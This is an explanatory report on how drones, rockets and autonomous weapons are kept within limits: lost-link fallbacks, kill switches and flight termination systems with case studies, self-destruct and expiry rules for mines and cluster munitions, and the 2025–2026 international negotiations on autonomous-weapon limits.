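For a survey drone, stopping might waste a flight worth $200, while continuing might cause an accident costing $1 million. Stopping is better if q is more than about 0.02%. If a commander considers a lost attack as bad as a mistaken one, stopping is better only if q is more than 50%.

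The formula also helps explain why armed forces prefer drones that continue their missions after losing contact. An army that expects jamming on every flight would lose nearly every mission if its drones stopped when jammed. Bystanders would suffer much of the harm from continuing, and a commander who gives little weight to that harm will choose to continue even when an impartial person would not.

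### Guidance that needs no link

The war in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards drones that depend less on radio. In 2025, The Daily Upside cited a Reuters report that Ukrainian personnel were frustrated with Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone because it struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. That year, Reuters still described Ukraine's sea drones as mainly remote-controlled.

One way to keep the operator in control is to use a fibre-optic drone, which trails a cable that carries commands and video and so has no radio link to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. They are the best available way to avoid the trade-off, but only as far as the cable reaches, and they still need a fallback in case the cable breaks.

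Another response is to automate only the end of the flight. Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (June 2026) that pilots in Ukraine still flew drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch to the target. Automating the last stretch makes jamming near the target less effective, but it also removes the last chance to call off an attack, when a pilot might notice a civilian. УНН's Ukrainian news report *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026) concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

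Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation*, reported in October that some of Russia's long-range drones can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, which makes them less dependent on satellites. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator.

Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said Kyiv had one jamming system against drones that use GPS and another against those controlled by radio. Russia therefore used autonomous guidance to attack the city "practically 'at random'" in early December 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. The attacks on December 2 killed at least nine people.

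Beskrestnov also said that under the standard program, a jammed drone keeps looking for a target as long as it has fuel, and that under another program it strikes anywhere. The Ukrainian site vlasti.net relayed this from the Financial Times in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) also reports him as saying that electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them. Jamming may still protect the building Russia originally chose, but the drone may then hit another one. Jamming would also block any attempt by Russia to recall the drone by radio.

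Much of this account comes from Beskrestnov, an official of a country under attack. The location of a strike can't prove what software the drone carried, because a hit on an apparently random building might be deliberate or a targeting error. But Beskrestnov had little reason to exaggerate the limits of his own side's defences, and Kryzhanivska's reporting on Russian designs is consistent with his description.

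Combining camera navigation with a fallback that continues the attack removes control over the drone. Camera navigation alone does not make a drone harder to confine, since it can also help protect a geofence from spoofing.

### Partial answers

Designers can vary the response to lost contact by area. A drone could land over open fields, return when it is over a town, and end its flight at the edge of its permitted area. The drone then needs to know where it is, and a false position would make it respond in the wrong way for its actual location. An attacker who can choose where to jam will choose a place where the drone's response suits them.

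**Recall windows** are fixed points on the route where the drone must receive confirmation before it continues. They work best outside the area where the operator expects jamming. For example, an attack drone might need confirmation 60 km before its target and turn back without it. If the drone continued at 180 km/h, no one could recall it during the last 20 minutes. Moving the window closer to the target shortens this period but makes the confirmation signal easier for the defender to jam.

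With **authority that lapses**, the drone may operate only for a limited time unless the operator renews its permission. Suppose each permission lasts ten minutes and the operator renews it every minute. A jammer then has to block the renewals for about ten minutes to stop the drone, so a short interruption does no harm. The operator can stop the drone by withholding renewals, even if jamming blocks every order, but at 20 m/s it could still travel 12 km before the permission ran out.

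A permission that expires unless it is renewed works as a lost-link timeout measured in minutes. An attacker with a strong enough jammer can still stop the drone by blocking renewals until the permission expires, so the drone still needs a safe way to stop. It also needs a clock that false satellite signals can't change, and renewals that no one can forge or reuse. An army that expects jamming throughout an attack would have to make the permission last longer than the attack, so it could no longer call the drone back by withholding a renewal.

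## Kill switches and flight termination systems

When a fallback goes wrong, a person may still be able to stop the machine with a kill switch. The simplest version is a relay, an electrically operated switch that cuts power to the motors or to the computer that controls them. Rockets and some larger unmanned aircraft carry a flight termination system, which engineers build separately from the normal flight controls. It may act on a radio command or automatically, and may use explosives.

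### Design choices

A designer has to decide what the relay does when it has no power or signal. A "power to stop" relay leaves the machine running until someone activates the relay, while a "power to run" relay needs continuous power or a continuous signal to keep the machine going.

| Design | If the switch fails | If someone jams the stop channel |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | The machine keeps running, and the fault can stay hidden | No one can stop the machine |
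| Power to run | The machine stops, whether or not it should | The machine stops |

Suppose that a drone's kill switch fails on one flight in 100 and its control link on one in 1,000, independently of each other. With a power-to-stop relay, the drone flies away when both fail, about once in 100,000 flights. With a power-to-run relay, flyaways almost disappear, but the drone crashes about once in 100 flights. The power-to-run relay is better only if a flyaway does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a crash inside the flight area, which is plausible if the area is empty and a town is nearby. If a common cause makes the switch fail in a tenth of the cases in which the link fails, the threshold drops to about 100.

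The stop channel can be one-way or two-way. With a one-way channel, the operator can find out whether it works only by using it. A two-way channel continuously sends back its status, so if it fails, the pilot can land while the ordinary controls still work. The return path can fail while the stop command still works, which causes some unnecessary landings.

If the kill switch shares a battery and radio with the flight controls, a flat battery disables both. Separate equipment is safer but adds weight. Two radios on different frequencies can still fail together if they share a box and it is damaged. The designer also has to choose how the machine checks that a stop order is genuine. Stricter checks make it harder for strangers to stop the machine but can also reject the operator's order.

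### The Goodwood flyaway

On July 4, 2019, the Australian company Alauda flew its Airspeeder Mk II at Goodwood Aerodrome for about 200 guests, most of them on a roof terrace. The aircraft was a 95 kg quadcopter, 3 m long, built at three-quarters the size of a planned racing craft that would carry a pilot. According to the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), it had no satellite navigation, so it had no geofence or return-to-home. If it lost the control link, it levelled itself and kept its last throttle setting. Only the kill switch could then bring it down before the battery ran out.

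The kill switch had its own battery and used a different radio frequency from the flight controls. To activate it, a crew member typed a command into a laptop connected to a bare transmitter by a USB cable. On the aircraft, the command opened a relay that cut power to the flight controller, and the motors stopped.

Alauda chose a relay that left the power on by default, so that the pilot would keep control of the aircraft if the kill switch failed. The link was one-way, so if the connection dropped, nobody would know until they needed the kill switch.

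Alauda had also never tested the switch's range at the site. The day before, the team had carried the control box to the edges of the flight area and checked the signal from the pilot's transmitter, but not the signal from the kill switch. The box was outside the aircraft at the time, so the test could not show whether the aluminium frame blocked the signal. The kill switch passed a ground check before take-off, but a ground check does not test the switch at flight distances or under the vibration of flight.

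About 65 seconds after take-off, the aircraft levelled off without a command. The pilot told the colleague beside him, who activated the kill switch, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a wheat field on the edge of Chichester, 40 m from occupied houses. No one was hurt. The wind was light, and the AAIB considered that a stronger wind could have carried the aircraft over the city.

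### What the AAIB could establish

The AAIB concluded that the pilot lost control because the link between the ground and the aircraft failed. It could not establish why the link failed, but thought it was probably because of either radio interference or a failure of the onboard control system. The pilot's transmitter was running at a hundredth of the power Alauda had used on all its flights in Australia, although the AAIB expected even this to be enough for the distance.

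The kill switch's failure is harder to explain. In the wreckage, the relay and a battery lead had come off the switch's circuit board. Either fault would have disabled the switch, but the crash may have caused both. After investigators reattached the parts, the switch worked in every test. The aircraft had no data recorder, so the AAIB could say only that the switch might have failed at any time after take-off without anyone noticing.

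The two systems may have failed for the same reason. Both were in one control box, which Alauda had taken from a second aircraft that had landed hard the previous day, and no one had inspected the box in detail. The systems' separate batteries and radios would not have protected them from damage to the box. However, the AAIB could not show that the hard landing had damaged either system.

In a report to the British regulator 48 days after the accident, Alauda claimed that the crew had not activated the kill switch because the aircraft was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed to investigators that events had unfolded differently. A two-way link with a log would have shown whether anyone had sent the kill command and whether the aircraft had received it.

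Alauda's safety assessment had described a radio failure as potentially catastrophic but "improbable", and listed the kill switch as one of the protections. It did not cover what would happen if the kill switch also failed. The AAIB thought a power-to-run relay, or a switch that activated automatically when the control link failed, would have been safer because the aircraft would probably have crashed inside the empty display area.

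The AAIB made 15 recommendations. Two asked the Civil Aviation Authority to set a minimum standard for safety systems on such aircraft and to require radio surveys from operators whose safety systems depend on a radio link. The authority issued guidance instead, replying that it was monitoring industry standards and that the law did not require survey reports. The entry for the survey recommendation is marked "Not Adequate - Closed".

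### Where a stopped aircraft lands

If its power were cut at a height of 20 m, the Airspeeder would take about two seconds to reach the ground. At its permitted speed of 11 m/s, it would travel 22 m horizontally in that time. But the AAIB found from video that it reached 25 m/s during the display, and at that speed it would travel about 50 m.

The safety zone between the display area and the spectators was 45 m wide, and the viewing platform was another 30 m beyond it. If the aircraft had left the display area towards the platform at 25 m/s, even an instant power cut would not have kept it inside the safety zone. To keep it from reaching the platform, the pilot would have had to recognise the problem and tell his colleague, and the colleague would have had to enter the command, all within about one second.

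A kill switch can keep a crash within a chosen area, but it does not make the crash gentler. The Airspeeder finally hit the ground with about 24,800 joules of energy. For comparison, European rules for low-risk flights prohibit intentional flight over uninvolved people by aircraft that can deliver more than 80 joules. Cutting the power at 20 m and 25 m/s could have caused a more violent crash, because the aircraft's height and speed would have given it about 48,000 joules in total, ignoring air resistance.

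People may also withhold a stop order because they fear the consequences. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village. The official death toll was six, but independent reports suggest that hundreds died. The rocket had a termination system. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told the journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan that China decided not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

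### The rocket-range standard

Rocket ranges have much stricter requirements. US military test ranges publish theirs in RCC 319, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard*, most recently issued in 2025. Sweden's Esrange launch site follows this standard with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

| | Goodwood kill switch | RCC 319 |
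|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | One switch | Normally two systems, each with its own power source |
| Location | In the same box as the flight controls | Redundant parts mounted apart, so that one event does not destroy both |
| Feedback | None | Signal strength, battery condition and readiness, sent to the ground |
| Testing | A check on the ground | Component tests beyond the expected flight conditions, then tests of the whole system |
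| Speed | As fast as someone can type the command | Usually no more than a quarter of a second from command to action |

The standard also forbids fuses that could disable the termination system if something goes wrong in flight. A fuse normally protects equipment by disconnecting it, but here ending the flight matters more than protecting the circuit from an overload. Once termination starts, it must be irrevocable.

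A range can add a fail-safe that ends the flight when the termination system loses power or its radio signal. The fail-safe works like a power-to-run relay and can destroy a healthy vehicle. To reduce that risk, engineers can connect two fail-safes so that neither acts unless both detect a failure. This arrangement doesn't protect against a jammer that blocks both receivers at once, because both fail-safes then detect a failure.

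Ranges adapt these rules to each vehicle and may, for example, allow a small one to carry redundant parts close together. A remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot can have a single independent termination system if its normal control link provides a second way to end the flight. Most of the standard would still be too heavy and expensive for a small commercial drone, but the feedback requirement is easier to adopt. A signal-strength reading for the kill switch might have warned the Goodwood crew before the pilot lost control.

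### How many tests would prove it

RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. If a system works with probability R on each independent trial, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To prove the requirement by testing alone, the series of successes has to be so long that a system with a reliability of only 0.999 would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

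0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The tester therefore needs 2,995 successes without a failure. With one failure, the number of tests needed rises to about 4,740. Thirty perfect trials would show only that the system works at least 90% of the time. A complete test destroys the vehicle, so the full series would use up 2,995 rockets and, at one test a week, take more than 57 years.

The Range Commanders Council considers the requirement met if a flight termination system complies with the design rules and passes component tests and preflight checks. Many of these tests are deliberately harsher than a real flight. For example, components must survive at least twice the largest predicted shock, and circuits must work after five times the expected number of uses.

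This is sensible, because a part that survives a severe test will probably survive a milder flight. But the 0.999 is then a prediction based on the design, not a measured success rate. The prediction also depends on engineers having thought to test the right conditions. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in a version checked in February 2026, sets the same figure for the equipment that sends the termination command. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, also recognises "reduced reliability" systems and published separate guidance for them in the Federal Register (2025).

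### Termination without a human

Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watched the rocket and sent the command to destroy it if necessary. In an autonomous system, a computer on the rocket compares its position and behaviour with stored rules and decides whether to destroy it. SpaceX's Falcon 9 flew with such a system from Cape Canaveral in 2017. Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan that a person typically needs three to five seconds to decide, while the computer needs milliseconds. The computer can also act when the rocket is over the horizon, out of reach of the range's antennas.

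An autonomous flight termination system does not need a radio command, so an attacker can't jam or forge one. But like a geofence, it depends on a correct position, and a false one could make it destroy a healthy rocket or fail to destroy one heading for a town. RCC 319 therefore requires at least two independent tracking sources and does not allow any single failure to produce an undetectable false position. A range must approve each mission before an autonomous system can replace the radio command.

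Combining satellite navigation with inertial sensors protects a rocket better than it protects a small drone. With the acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² from the earlier drone example, the position calculated from inertial sensors alone would be off by about 1.25 km after 500 seconds. An error that large would make the sensors useless for keeping a drone on a farm, but they could still reveal a large false shift in the reported position of a rocket whose safety limits are many kilometres away. Rockets also usually carry much better sensors.

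### Starship's delayed break-up

On April 20, 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket with the Super Heavy booster for the first time. After the rocket left its expected path, its autonomous flight termination system issued a destruct command. The FAA (2023) wrote that the rocket broke up after an "unexpected delay".

The delay was about 40 seconds, according to O'Callaghan and Payload's *SpaceX Files Its Starship Mishap Report to the FAA*. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put it at nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023). The rocket tumbled in one piece during that time, then broke up over the Gulf of Mexico. A rocket moving at 500 m/s would travel 20 km in 40 seconds.

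SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected. Musk said the system took too long to rupture the tanks and needed a much longer detonating cord. He thought denser air at a lower altitude had helped break the rocket apart. When O'Callaghan wrote about the accident several months later, no official account of exactly what had gone wrong had been made public, and it was unclear whether the explosives had contributed to the break-up.

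If Musk's explanation is right, the system detected the problem and sent the correct command, but the explosives were too weak for the rocket. Neither 2,995 successful firings of the detonators on a test stand nor a limit on the time between command and firing would have revealed this. Engineers would have needed a realistic test of the tanks or a better calculation of how they break, and RCC 319 does call for a break-up analysis.

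The FAA accepted 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. SpaceX tested an upgraded version on a booster before the next launch. On the second flight, in November 2023, the autonomous system triggered again under its safety rules, according to an FAA account that MyRGV reported.

### False stop orders

A stop channel lets anyone who can use or imitate it bring down the machine, even by accident. On March 29, 1999, a $45 million Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, was flying at 41,000 feet over China Lake in California when it received a termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that a team there was trying out the command for another Global Hawk test. The drone shut down its engine, erased its classified data, set its control surfaces for a spiral dive and crashed in the desert.

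The termination system had worked correctly. The programme manager, Bob Ettinger, told Norris that the aircraft was high enough to receive the signal, although the transmitter was more than 250 km away. At 41,000 feet, an aircraft is in line of sight of transmitters up to about 400 km away. The two ranges were in separate areas and did not have to coordinate their frequencies day to day. The Air Force's investigation led to changes in flight procedures, according to FlightGlobal.

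A mistaken belief about the vehicle can also cause a false stop. In May 2017, a safety officer ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket after losing contact with it at an altitude of 224 km. The company later traced the loss of contact to a programming error in ground equipment. The officer had good reason for the order, since a rocket that no one can track might be off course. But an attacker who interrupted the tracking data might get the same result without sending a stop order.

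RCC 319 reduces the risk of accidental termination by requiring a valid "arm" command before the system accepts a "terminate" command. Random noise is very unlikely to produce both in the right order. But the sequence doesn't prove who sent the commands, and a person who can imitate one may be able to imitate the other. Protection against forgery requires a secret key, because without one, anyone who knows the command format can construct a valid command.

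A key would not necessarily have saved the Global Hawk. If every aircraft of the type accepted the same key, an authenticated test command meant for one could still bring down another. Giving each aircraft its own key would prevent this, but crews would have more keys to manage and more chances to load the wrong one.

### Blocked stop orders

Authentication can cause a machine to reject a genuine stop order. The operator's key may have expired, or the aircraft may have the wrong one. If orders carry a time stamp so that no one can record and reuse them, a wrong clock can make a new order look old. Authentication also makes the message longer, so interference is more likely to corrupt it. These problems are most likely to appear in an emergency, when someone may be using a spare transmitter or standing in for the usual operator.

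The reliability target allows only one failure in 1,000, which leaves little room for such mistakes. If crews load the wrong key on one flight in 500, that error causes twice the permitted number of failures even if the receiver and explosives work perfectly. An authenticated test of the whole channel before each flight would catch most wrong keys, but not a fault that develops in the air.

An attacker can also block the order by jamming, which authentication does not prevent. The federal launch rules forbid any single failure that would either block a termination command or send an unwanted one. An attacker can try to cause either, and the usual protections against one can make the other more likely. Adding more transmitters with the authority to stop the machine makes the order harder to block, but also gives an attacker more equipment to steal or take over. Requiring two people to approve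 each order prevents some false stops, but delays real ones and blocks them if either person can't be reached.

A system can avoid part of this conflict if the aircraft's permission to fly lapses unless the operator renews it, as in the lost-link designs. A wrong key then stops the aircraft or keeps it on the ground instead of blocking a stop order, but a jammer can still bring the aircraft down by blocking the renewals.

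## Self-destruct timers and legal limits on the area and duration of autonomous weapons

A timer or battery inside a weapon can still end its operation when jamming blocks a stop order. States have made rules about built-in expiry for more than a century. The eighth Hague Convention, of 1907, forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines at sea unless the mines become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. It also forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

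### Three ways for a weapon to expire

A **self-destruct timer** counts down, then sets off a charge that destroys the weapon. It needs a working clock, power and a charge that fires. The clock doesn't need an outside signal. An ordinary quartz oscillator with an error of 20 parts per million drifts about 52 seconds in 30 days, which is too little to matter for a mine. If the timer takes its time from satellites instead, a spoofer could delay the expiry.

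**Self-deactivation** leaves the weapon intact but unable to work, because an essential part has run down. For example, a mine whose fuze needs electricity can't explode on contact once its battery is flat.

When a drone or loitering munition **runs out of fuel or charge**, it comes down wherever it is, possibly with a live warhead. A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area before it attacks.

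| Mechanism | What it needs | Precision | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruct timer | A clock, power and a working charge | Seconds or minutes | Fragments, or a live weapon if it fails |
| Self-deactivation | Nothing except time | Days or weeks | An inert weapon that still contains explosive |
| Empty tank or battery | Nothing except use | Minutes, or longer for large aircraft | A wreck, perhaps with a live warhead |

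Running out of fuel or battery power is the hardest kind of expiry to interfere with from a distance, because an attacker can't refuel or recharge a weapon by radio. It is imprecise because how fast a weapon uses energy depends on temperature, wind, weight and the age of the battery. If a battery lasts between 30 and 50 minutes, a drone flying at 100 km/h could come down anywhere along a stretch of about 33 km. Designers also tend to include a reserve so that the weapon doesn't fail early, and this keeps a stray weapon dangerous for longer.

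An owner with access to the weapon can easily make it run longer by fitting a larger battery. A time limit set by battery life therefore protects much better against an outsider or a software fault than against an armed force that wants its weapons to last longer.

### The standard for mines

The clearest numerical standard for expiry is in the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The standard applies to anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or other launchers scatter from a distance, because nobody can reliably record where each one lands.

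At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 working as a mine after 120 days. For 10,000 activated mines, this gives:

- after 30 days, up to 1,000 mines that have not destroyed themselves,
- after 120 days, up to 10 mines that still function.

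If the timers only just meet their target, the backup may fail in at most 10 of the remaining 1,000 mines, or 1%. That limit includes backup failures that share a cause with the timer failures. If the same fault disabled both the timer and the backup in 50 of the 1,000 mines, at least 50 mines would still function after 120 days, five times the permitted number, however well the backup worked in the others.

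The failure of a shared part can sometimes make a weapon safe. If a mine's timer and fuze use the same battery, a flat battery stops the timer but also disables the fuze. But if a geofence and its backup use the same position signal, a problem with that signal can defeat both.

The standard has two gaps that matter to people living nearby. It covers only activated mines, so a mine that never armed doesn't count as a failure. It also limits only the number of mines that still function, so as many as 990 of the 10,000 could be lying on the ground after 120 days, inert but full of explosive. A deminer can't tell these by sight from the 10 that could still function, and has to treat every one as live.

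The 1991 Gulf War gives reason for caution about claimed failure rates. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that American forces had used about 118,000 self-destructing mines, and that the Pentagon put the failure rate at one in 10,000. At that rate about 12 mines would have remained, but a clearance contractor found well over 1,000 in one sector of Kuwait. Some of them may never have armed, which would explain part of the difference but wouldn't make clearance easier. The later 10% standard would have allowed about 11,800 of the mines to miss their self-destruct time.

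### The M85 in Lebanon

Cluster munitions are a harsher test of self-destruct mechanisms. A shell or rocket opens in the air and scatters small bomblets that are supposed to explode on impact. Those that don't can kill people years later. One version of the Israeli M85 bomblet has a mechanism that is supposed to destroy it some seconds after it fails to explode on impact. Its supporters claimed a failure rate below 1%, and many governments treated it as a model of a reliable cluster munition. The British Ministry of Defence, whose forces fired about 100,000 of these bomblets in Iraq in 2003, put the rate at about 2%.

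Israel used self-destructing M85 bomblets in southern Lebanon in 2006. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, by Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern (Norwegian People's Aid, 2007), estimated that about 10% had failed. At that rate, 10,000 bomblets would leave about 1,000 unexploded on the ground, compared with fewer than 100 at a failure rate below 1%.

Field estimates also have errors. Investigators have to work out how many shells hit a site, multiply by the number of bomblets per shell and compare the result with the number of duds. Five duds from a shell that carried 50 bomblets is a rate of 10%. The true rate would be higher if residents had already removed some duds, and the true average across sites would be lower if investigators mostly visited places where people had reported duds. But neither error easily explains a gap of ten times or more.

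A better explanation is that the conditions differed. Armies usually test such munitions over hard, open ground, where a bomblet lands cleanly. In Lebanon, many fell through trees or onto soft soil. The self-destruct mechanism also depended on the main fuze. It started only once the bomblet had armed, so one that failed to arm in the air had no working backup. Nobody in Lebanon was trying to defeat the mechanism, so its failure rate under deliberate interference could only have been the same or higher.

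This evidence influenced the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, which does not exempt a weapon merely because its submunitions self-destruct. A weapon is exempt only if it has fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than 4 kg, can detect and attack a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. The United States did not join the treaty. It had planned to stop using cluster munitions after 2018 if they left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, but the Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017.

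### Time limits and abort functions in loitering munitions

Manufacturers publish how long their loitering munitions can fly and whether an operator can cancel an attack. AeroVironment, an American company, gave the original version of its small Switchblade 300 an endurance of about 15 minutes and a "wave-off" function that lets the operator call off an attack shortly before impact. Israel Aerospace Industries advertises an endurance of up to nine hours for its much larger Harop, whose operator can abort an attack and send the weapon back to wait. UVision, another Israeli company, offers parachute recovery for some of its Hero munitions, so an unused weapon doesn't have to be destroyed.

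The Harpy, an older relative of the Harop, searches for radar signals and attacks their source without an operator choosing the individual target. According to published descriptions, it destroys itself if it finds no radar before its time runs out.

These descriptions come mostly from the manufacturers. They show that the functions exist, but not how often the functions fail. Wave-off, like any other commanded termination, depends on a working radio link. An expiry mechanism matters most for weapons that keep operating without contact.

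Endurance also limits area. A weapon that leaves its route at speed v with a remaining flight time T can travel at most

r = v × T

plus any help from the wind. At 100 km/h, 15 minutes gives a radius of 25 km, and nine hours gives 900 km. The original Switchblade's radio link reached about 10 km, so even this short-lived weapon could in principle fly well beyond its operator's reach.

This is a very loose geofence, but spoofing cannot stretch it because it does not depend on a position reading. A crew can tighten it by setting a timer or loading less fuel. If a weapon that can fly for nine hours has a one-hour task, a one-hour timer cuts the radius from 900 to 100 km. Loading fuel for one hour does nearly the same without relying on a clock or an explosive charge, but it leaves no reserve for a headwind or a delayed attack. The lack of a reserve matters more the less certain the commander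 is about where the target is.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires developers to ensure through testing that weapons complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing.

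The directive sets no maximum in minutes or kilometres, so a weapon meant to search a large area for a day could comply as well as one meant to search a single field for ten minutes. The weapon may also request operator input instead of ending the engagement, but that option is less useful under jamming, when it can't get an answer. On a sensible reading, the rule then leaves only termination, though designers still have to decide how long the weapon may wait for a reply.

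The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. It also applies the Pentagon's AI principles, which include the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

The directive's most relevant requirement for containment is about testing. Developers must show that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Jamming and spoofing are obvious countermeasures, so a serious test should include them. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular weapon's limits passed such a test or how demanding the test was.

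### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* (Kampmark, 2026) describes a joint appeal in August 2026 in which the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general repeated the call for both bans.

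For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed limiting the types of target, where people may use the weapons, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of their use. It also wanted humans to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time.

Its argument for limits on time and area is that a commander can judge whether an attack is lawful only with some idea of what the weapon may encounter. That judgement goes out of date as people move around, and it covers less of what could happen as the area grows. A commander who has watched a road for an hour may know that no civilians are on it now, but not whether a bus will use it this evening. This reasoning applies even when the weapon and its software work perfectly.

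### The UN draft

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years, recently in a Group of Governmental Experts. In an earlier report, the group said that states should limit the duration and scope of these weapons' operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The group's draft of December 18, 2025, the *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS (2025), went into more detail. It listed several measures that states "should" take to keep weapons under human judgement and control:

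- limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously,
- keep the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention,
- make sure that people can deactivate it in a timely manner "and/or" build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation,
- confine its operation to a defined perimeter.

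The "and/or" would let a state follow that measure with a radio stop command alone, which a jammer can block, and leave out the built-in expiry, which would still work under jamming. The draft also doesn't specify how the weapon should locate its perimeter, so a fence that depends entirely on satellite navigation would fit the wording.

Elsewhere, the draft sets a stricter rule, prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. A lawyer could argue that this already covers a weapon whose perimeter fails under jamming that its user expects. The argument seems sound, but a state could reply that a weapon's effects depend on much more than its position, and that its warhead and target recognition limit them.

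The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without intervention by its human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the new definition refers to weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required functional integration. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and the closest weapon may attack, so the combination of sensor, computer and weapon can change from one attack to the next.

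A perimeter is easy to assign to a single drone but harder to assign to a network whose sensors cover a whole front. Time limits have a similar problem. If one munition expires after 20 minutes and the network sends another to the same place, each munition keeps to its limit, but the operation can continue all day. An effective limit would have to cover the operation as well as the individual weapon.

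The December draft is not a reliable guide to what states finally accepted. At a preparatory meeting a few days after the adoption, Austria said that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been deleted, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, Turkey's delegate put on record the view that references to control and human judgement should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript of that session.

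### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026).

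*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of the mandate changed on the last night of talks. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. At about 2 a.m., the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. A future instrument could still limit area and duration, but the mandate does not require it to.

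The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. A clear majority supported binding rules. Farge puts the number at around 100 countries, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. Fewer had endorsed the draft itself. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later.

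Supporters argue that general law leaves too much to interpretation. Austria told the preparatory meeting that differing national approaches could undermine the law of war. Reuters (2026) reported in March that others saw gaps in accountability because existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Turkey also opposes a binding instrument. The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. Russia also told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have significant advantages in complying with the law of war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Britain and China took less definite positions at that meeting. Britain wanted a new mandate that could command broad support, while China supported developing rules through consensus-based negotiations.

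The United States already accepts some limits, since Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to operate within a timeframe and an area. The disagreement is more about who sets the limits and who can enforce them. A government can revise its own directive or grant exceptions, while a treaty would give other states grounds to object. This matters for civilians near a target because the area a commander intends may be far larger than a treaty would allow.

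Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty negotiated both that way after failing to get what they wanted by consensus, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons could be stricter and arrive sooner than one reached by consensus, but it might not bind the armies most likely to use them.

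### How a state would show that a limit holds

None of these texts sets out how a state should prove that a limit survives jamming or spoofing.

| Text | Limits on time and area | Permitted failure rate | Testing against an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II | 30 and 120 days, for mines | 10% and 1 in 1,000 | Not mentioned |
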